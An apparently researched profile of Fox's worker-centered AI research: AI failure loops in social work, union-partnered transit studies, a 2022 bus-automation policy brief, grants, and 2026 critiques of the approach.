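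The loop starts when developers and managers misunderstand a job and leave the workers out of the design. They build a tool around the organization's goals and evaluate it in ways that make it look good. The workers have to use the tool and are blamed when it disappoints. This seems to confirm that they weren't very skilled, and developers and managers begin the next tool with the same misunderstanding of the job.

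The paper applies this to social work, home health care and schoolteaching, three relatively low-paid jobs done mostly by women. Its best example is the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which helps social workers decide which reports of child mistreatment to investigate. The tool gives each case a risk score from 1 to 20, based on the predicted chance that the authorities will remove the child from home within two years. This differs from the immediate danger to the child, which the law required the workers to consider.

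The developers asked for the workers' views only after building the model. The workers then had to use the tool and felt pressure not to disagree with it too often. One said that replies to their feedback about a score tended to explain why the score was right.

Undervaluing a job can't be the only reason these AI tools fail, because doctors have had plenty of bad ones too. The difference, the authors argue, was that doctors could ignore them. Developers who wanted doctors to use the next version had to find out what doctors needed. Home health aides had much less power to refuse, and developers had paid them little attention. A 2022 survey of the research found only nine studies that contributed technology to support aides, and in seven of those, the technology was also meant for other groups.

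I find the comparison with doctors plausible, but it isn't a controlled one.

Doctors' work is also better funded, and hospitals may be keener to buy tools for expensive staff. The paper is a review of earlier research, and the authors chose the three occupations because they had worked with people in those jobs. They didn't look systematically for undervalued jobs in which AI had succeeded, which would be the obvious way to test the theory.

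More capable AI could break the loop where the original problem was that the tool made too many mistakes. It wouldn't have been enough in the child-welfare case, because a social worker with perfect predictions of every removal over the next two years still wouldn't have known whether a child was in danger that night.

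## How does her lab work with unions, and what recognition and criticism has the work met?

At Carnegie Mellon, Fox's research group was the Tech Solidarity Lab. Its stated aims are broader than labor. According to the Tech Solidarity Lab's *About Our Lab*, its members want communities to drive more of the development of technology, and they combine design with participatory research, in which the people affected help to do the research. They sort their work into three themes:

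- **Futures of work:** why organizations bring AI and automation into waste, care, hospitality and transportation, and what happens to frontline staff.
- **Emergent mobilities:** how new transport technologies affect sidewalks and public transit.
- **Community governance of technology:** how the public could shape the design and regulation of public technology.

Some of the lab's papers have little to do with jobs. Doctoral candidate Jordan Taylor led one on queer artists who challenge the assumptions of generative AI, and another on software that scores the aesthetic quality of images. The other doctoral students on the lab's page are Cella Sum, who led the 2025 study of workplace surveillance, and Shivani Kapania.

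Three of the six listed alumni took academic posts. Esther Kang, who led the airport study, is an assistant professor at the University of Wisconsin–Madison, and Chinar Mehta has a similar post in Bangalore. Franchesca Spektor is a postdoctoral fellow at UC San Diego's Labor Center. Hunter Akridge, who led the bus research, is a doctoral student in anthropology at Princeton. Alex Ahmed is a developer and part-owner of a technology cooperative. Bobbie Fan works on data justice for the Black Equity Coalition and sits on the board of Pittsburgh Regional Transit, which employs bus operators.

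The lab's future is unclear. Its page dates from before Fox's move and describes it as part of the HCII, and Hindi doesn't mention the lab in the Michigan announcement. Doctoral students don't automatically change universities with their adviser, so Fox may have to build a new group while supervising students in Pittsburgh.

Fox's main faculty collaborators are Samantha Shorey, Nikolas Martelaro and Jodi Forlizzi. Shorey did much of the fieldwork at the recycling plant. Martelaro, also at the HCII, has been Fox's partner in the transit research and probably supplied much of its expertise on how people interact with automated vehicles. Forlizzi has a background in design research and has also made the policy case for this kind of work. In *A Vision for Centering Workers in Technology Development*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, she and her co-authors argue that publicly funded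 research on AI and automation must include partnerships with workers, and that researchers should consult them through their unions. One of their reasons is that workers pay for this research through their taxes.

### How the union partnerships work

The clearest example of the lab's work with unions is a yearlong diary study of transit operators in the United States and Canada. Carnegie Mellon University's *Researchers Partner with Mass Transit Operators for Better Technology* names three labor partners: the Amalgamated Transit Union (ATU), the largest transit union in the two countries; the Transport Workers Union (TWU), which represents airline and railroad workers as well as bus operators; and the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, which belongs to the main federation of American unions and works on technology for all of them. It is unclear how the three divided the work, or whether any of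 them had a formal say over the research questions.

The unions already had their own views. In a paper on automation, the Transport Workers Union (2021) wrote that driverless vehicles were inevitable and called for deliberate policies and vigorous oversight. Fox and Martelaro asked how new technology affects operators' safety, workload and needs. A union would also want to know this, whereas a bus manufacturer might be more interested in how soon a bus could run without an operator.

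Unions can also help researchers reach workers without going through the employer. At the airport, by contrast, Fox's team had started out mostly among managers. An operator may also be more willing to write in a diary that the agency's equipment doesn't work if the union has vouched for the researchers who will read it.

The team then uses the diaries in its design work. Several operators reported switching off lane-centering systems, which use cameras to detect lane edges, because buses are so wide that the systems beeped constantly. An engineer who tested the system only in cars would have missed this. The team also hopes to develop tools that help operators and passengers communicate, such as an app that lets disabled passengers ask for help before they board.

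Fox says the unions' involvement often surprises people, who assume that automation will replace workers. She says operators are strongly interested in driver assistance if it is well designed. They may like lane centering in their own cars and can see how it would relieve some of the physical strain of the job. She also points out that automation in aviation led to higher requirements for training and skill. A union has an interest in that outcome because an employer can't easily replace highly trained staff.

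Researchers and unions can each take the results to policymakers. Carnegie Mellon announced that the team would present the diary research at a summit held by the US Department of Transportation. The department also funded the research through a university research center. There is clearer evidence of unions using an earlier policy brief.

### The 2022 brief on bus automation

In *How to Make Sense of Bus Transit Automation* (2022), Martelaro, Fox and four co-authors advised federal policymakers that buses and vans would very probably still need skilled operators as automation advanced. Martelaro and Fox contributed equally, and their co-authors included Forlizzi and Raj Rajkumar, a developer of autonomous vehicles. The Department of Transportation, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Hillman Family Foundation and several parts of the university funded the work, with no funding from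 unions.

Much of the argument is about people and automated systems sharing control. The brief uses the standard scale of driving automation, which runs from Level 0 (none) to Level 5 (a vehicle that can drive itself anywhere). At Level 3, the vehicle drives itself in some conditions, but a person must be ready to take over. The operator does less routine driving but must handle the hardest moments, often with only seconds to react. Driving skills can also fade from lack of practice.

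Martelaro and colleagues give two examples of how this can go wrong. In Las Vegas in 2017, a truck backed into an autonomous shuttle that had stopped for it. The attendant, an experienced bus driver, pressed the emergency button but had no time to switch to manual control and move the shuttle. At the Tokyo Games, an operator overrode an autonomous shuttle, assuming that a pedestrian could see it and would wait. The pedestrian was a blind Paralympian, and the shuttle hit him.

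The paper attributes the Tokyo crash to poor teamwork between person and machine, and concludes that operators need better training and controls. But a supporter of driverless buses could argue for removing the operator instead, since the person made the mistake by overruling the machine. The example shows that shared control is dangerous, but either the person or the machine could be given full control.

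Their stronger argument is that replacing operators with a self-driving system could save far fewer passengers' lives on buses than in cars. About 40 people a year die while riding in buses of all kinds in the US, compared with 23,000 in cars and other light vehicles, and the death rate per mile traveled is also much lower on buses. For pedestrians, however, they quote the ATU's estimate that blind spots on buses kill one a week, which is a reason to give operators better warning systems.

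They also discuss safety inside the bus. The industry had no standard for wheelchair ramps and restraints that worked without a driver. In one survey, people expected autonomous buses to be safer on the road but were more worried about their safety on board.

The brief makes five recommendations:

1. The Department of Transportation should study the new tasks and stresses that operators face as they go from driving to supervising.
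2. Federal agencies should support research on safety systems, and update their rules when new technology proves safer. For example, they might allow cameras in place of mirrors.
3. The department should develop new oversight for buses and vans that companies market as able to run without an operator on board.
4. Federal agencies should analyze the hazards of Levels 3 to 5 in transit and help local agencies do the same, with frontline workers and their unions taking part.
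5. The department should invest in infrastructure for collecting and sharing data, including reports of incidents inside buses.

None of these would require an operator on board, though the brief argues elsewhere that operators need to be there to notice hazards the system misses. It accepts, however, that fully automated vehicles may suit some niches, such as slow shuttles in controlled environments, and it calls for the hazard analysis to consider buses both with and without a trained operator.

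The Transport Workers Union (TWU) was less cautious. On the day the brief came out, the union announced in a press release, *Carnegie Mellon University researchers echo what TWU has long said* (2022), that human operators "must remain onboard". Its president, John Samuelsen, said the researchers had concluded that robotic buses could not replace skilled operators at any level of automation. The researchers had made a forecast based on the technology of the time, but Samuelsen presented it as permanently true.

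Others described the same forecast differently. Carnegie Mellon University said in *New Research Offers Recommendations for Integrating Autonomous Driving Tech Into Public Transportation* that the technology probably wouldn't replace operators "anytime soon". Streetsblog, in *Will Autonomous Buses Force Drivers Out of a Job* (2022), wrote of imperfect automation lasting for the next few decades. The difference matters more now than in 2022, because AI has improved so quickly that a forecast about driving from that year needs rechecking.

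Fox and Martelaro continued to promote the brief, presenting *Considerations on the Future of Human-Automation Teaming in the Transit Workforce* at an operations and safety forum in southwestern Pennsylvania in October 2023 (Fox and Martelaro, 2023). Whether any federal agency acted on the recommendations is unconfirmed.

### Grants and awards

Fox's largest known grant is a CAREER award, which the NSF gives to early-career faculty. The award, number 2442153, runs from June 2025 to May 2030. The NSF estimates it will total $658,622 and had committed $383,675 by June 2026.

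With this money, Fox and colleagues plan to study AI in the food industry's ordering systems, kitchen robots and cleaning machines. They will observe workplaces and industry events, interview workers, managers and developers, and then design prototypes with workers. The June 2026 record lists Carnegie Mellon as the recipient. NSF normally makes its grants to universities, so moving the project to Michigan with Fox would require a transfer, which has not been confirmed.

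Two smaller NSF grants also match known projects. One of them, *The Transformation of Essential Work*, provided $129,616 for research on how employers introduced AI in response to COVID-19. It very likely paid for part of the airport and recycling research.

The second is a $300,000 planning grant from the National Science Foundation, scheduled to run from October 2024 to September 2026. Fox shares it with Lilly Irani and Nantina Vgontzas, a labor scholar at the City University of New York, according to CUNY SLU (2024). They proposed to develop a "participatory labor impact assessment" for AI in taxis, transit and logistics. It resembles an environmental impact assessment, except that the people the technology would affect, including workers, passengers and people who live near warehouses, help to judge its effects.

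Fox writes on her website that her work has won awards at CSCW, CHI and DIS, but she doesn't name the papers or give the years. An online aggregator credits her with prizes in 2025 at CSCW, CHI and HRI, the main conference on human-robot interaction. Those prizes are unconfirmed, and it would be unwise to repeat them as fact until a conference or university confirms them.

### Talks and public writing

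When the brief came out, Fox warned that automation could "intensify work" and said transit authorities should look into this before buying the technology. Discussing the diary study, she said that a pilot has minutes to correct a problem, while a bus driver has seconds. She also said that operators are often the first to respond to a health emergency and sometimes refer passengers to social services.

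In a talk at Northeastern University, Fox described efforts to work with labor to assess AI's effects, and to give workers a say in how employers introduce and govern it. She has a contributor page at Tech Policy Press, a publication on technology and democracy. Her website mentions coverage of her research in *Politico*, *Wired* and the Associated Press.

### Objections to working through unions

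A union partner can influence which workplaces researchers study and whose complaints they hear. Only about one in ten American workers belongs to a union, and union members have more protection than most workers when they criticize an employer. The lab's hotel study relied on unionized attendants, so its findings may not apply to hotels where an attendant could lose her job for objecting to the software. Unions also must agree on a common position, which may hide disagreements among their members.

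There are some good replies to this criticism. Going through managers also introduces bias, and probably a worse one for research on workers' experiences. No union funded the transit brief, and one of its authors builds autonomous vehicles. Fox also reports operators' enthusiasm for driver assistance, which suggests she isn't simply repeating a case against automation. The CAREER project should better test whether her approach depends on having a union to work with, because unions are rare in much of the food industry.

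As the TWU's press release suggests, researchers also can't control what a partner does with their findings. In *Revisiting Worker-Centered Design*, Ma, Zimmerman and colleagues (2026) call this "institutional reframing" and warn that platforms, governments and worker organizations may all serve their own ends with projects meant to help workers. The union's overstatement is a mild case, since most of its operators presumably want to keep their jobs, but it could make a transit agency trust the research less.

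### Two critiques from 2026

Ma and colleagues, including John Zimmerman of Fox's former department, cite the lab's bus studies among their examples of worker-centered design. They draw on four years of research on food delivery to argue that this approach often focuses on one group of workers and overlooks others. During a 2025 price war between Chinese delivery platforms, orders at small restaurants rose to several times what they could normally handle. Kitchen staff had to work faster for the same fixed wages. Couriers facing strict delivery times pressed the kitchens to hurry, so software that sped up pickups for couriers could have made things worse for cooks.

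Their own prototype also went wrong. It let couriers share good places to wait, such as a shady tree or a friendly restaurant, but many didn't want to give away their spots to competitors. Others used it to flag "difficult customers" and "unfriendly neighborhoods", which could stigmatize the people who lived there.

Ma and colleagues also complain that most worker-centered research ends in suggestions that nobody puts into practice. Turkopticon, which Irani co-founded, is one of the few exceptions they name. They want designers to learn more about policy and economics, and to present proposals in terms that employers care about, such as the risk of breaking an upcoming law.

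This criticism only partly applies to Fox's work. The transit brief addressed policy, and the labor impact assessment would include passengers and residents as well as several kinds of workers. But the hotel and airport studies produced ideas for better technology without showing that an employer adopted them. Food delivery also differs from city buses because couriers compete with each other and often have no union, while a transit union can at least take a proposal into negotiations with the employer.

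Qin and Cheon (2026) make a more theoretical objection in *Labor, Capital, and Machine*. They think HCI researchers describe workers' experiences well but too rarely explain what causes them. They recommend labor process theory, a tradition that began with Karl Marx. In this theory, an employer buys a worker's capacity to work for a certain time and then has to get as much actual work out of it as possible. Managers' methods of control, including software, are ways of doing this.

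Qin and Cheon give wage theft as one example. A designer who relies on workers' accounts might build an app that records unpaid hours. Qin and Cheon would also ask how the employer divided up the job so that some of the time didn't count as work, and would try to change that. They mention Fox's "patchwork" as one of many kinds of hidden work that HCI researchers have identified. They think researchers should go on to ask how companies profit from this work.

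That challenge is fair to the hotel study, where the attendants' suggestions mostly didn't address the hotel's reasons for using the software, but it is less fair to Fox's work as a whole. *Managerial Visions* was mainly about why managers buy monitoring technology, and the paper on AI failure loops proposes a cause for repeated failures. The theory also doesn't fit all of her cases equally well. The airport ran its robots partly to reassure passengers, and a public bus agency doesn't profit from its operators as a factory owner does.

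The two critiques partly conflict. Ma and colleagues advise designers to align their proposals with employers' incentives so that more of them get adopted. Qin and Cheon would worry that such proposals leave the employer's control intact, or even help workers accept it. Working with unions partly resolves this conflict, because a union can press for changes that the employer has no incentive to make. But a union can't do much about conflicts between its members and other workers.

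Members of the lab have also raised doubts about their kind of research. Sum led a 2025 CSCW paper, *"You're in a Ferrari. I'm Waiting for the Bus"*, about the tensions that arise when universities work with community groups. The quotation in the title suggests that one of them is the gap in resources between a university and its partners.

As Fox's move from Pittsburgh to Michigan shows, a professor can leave for a better job in another state, and a neighborhood group in Pittsburgh then has to find another researcher. The national transit unions should be easier to keep as partners because they also have members in Michigan.
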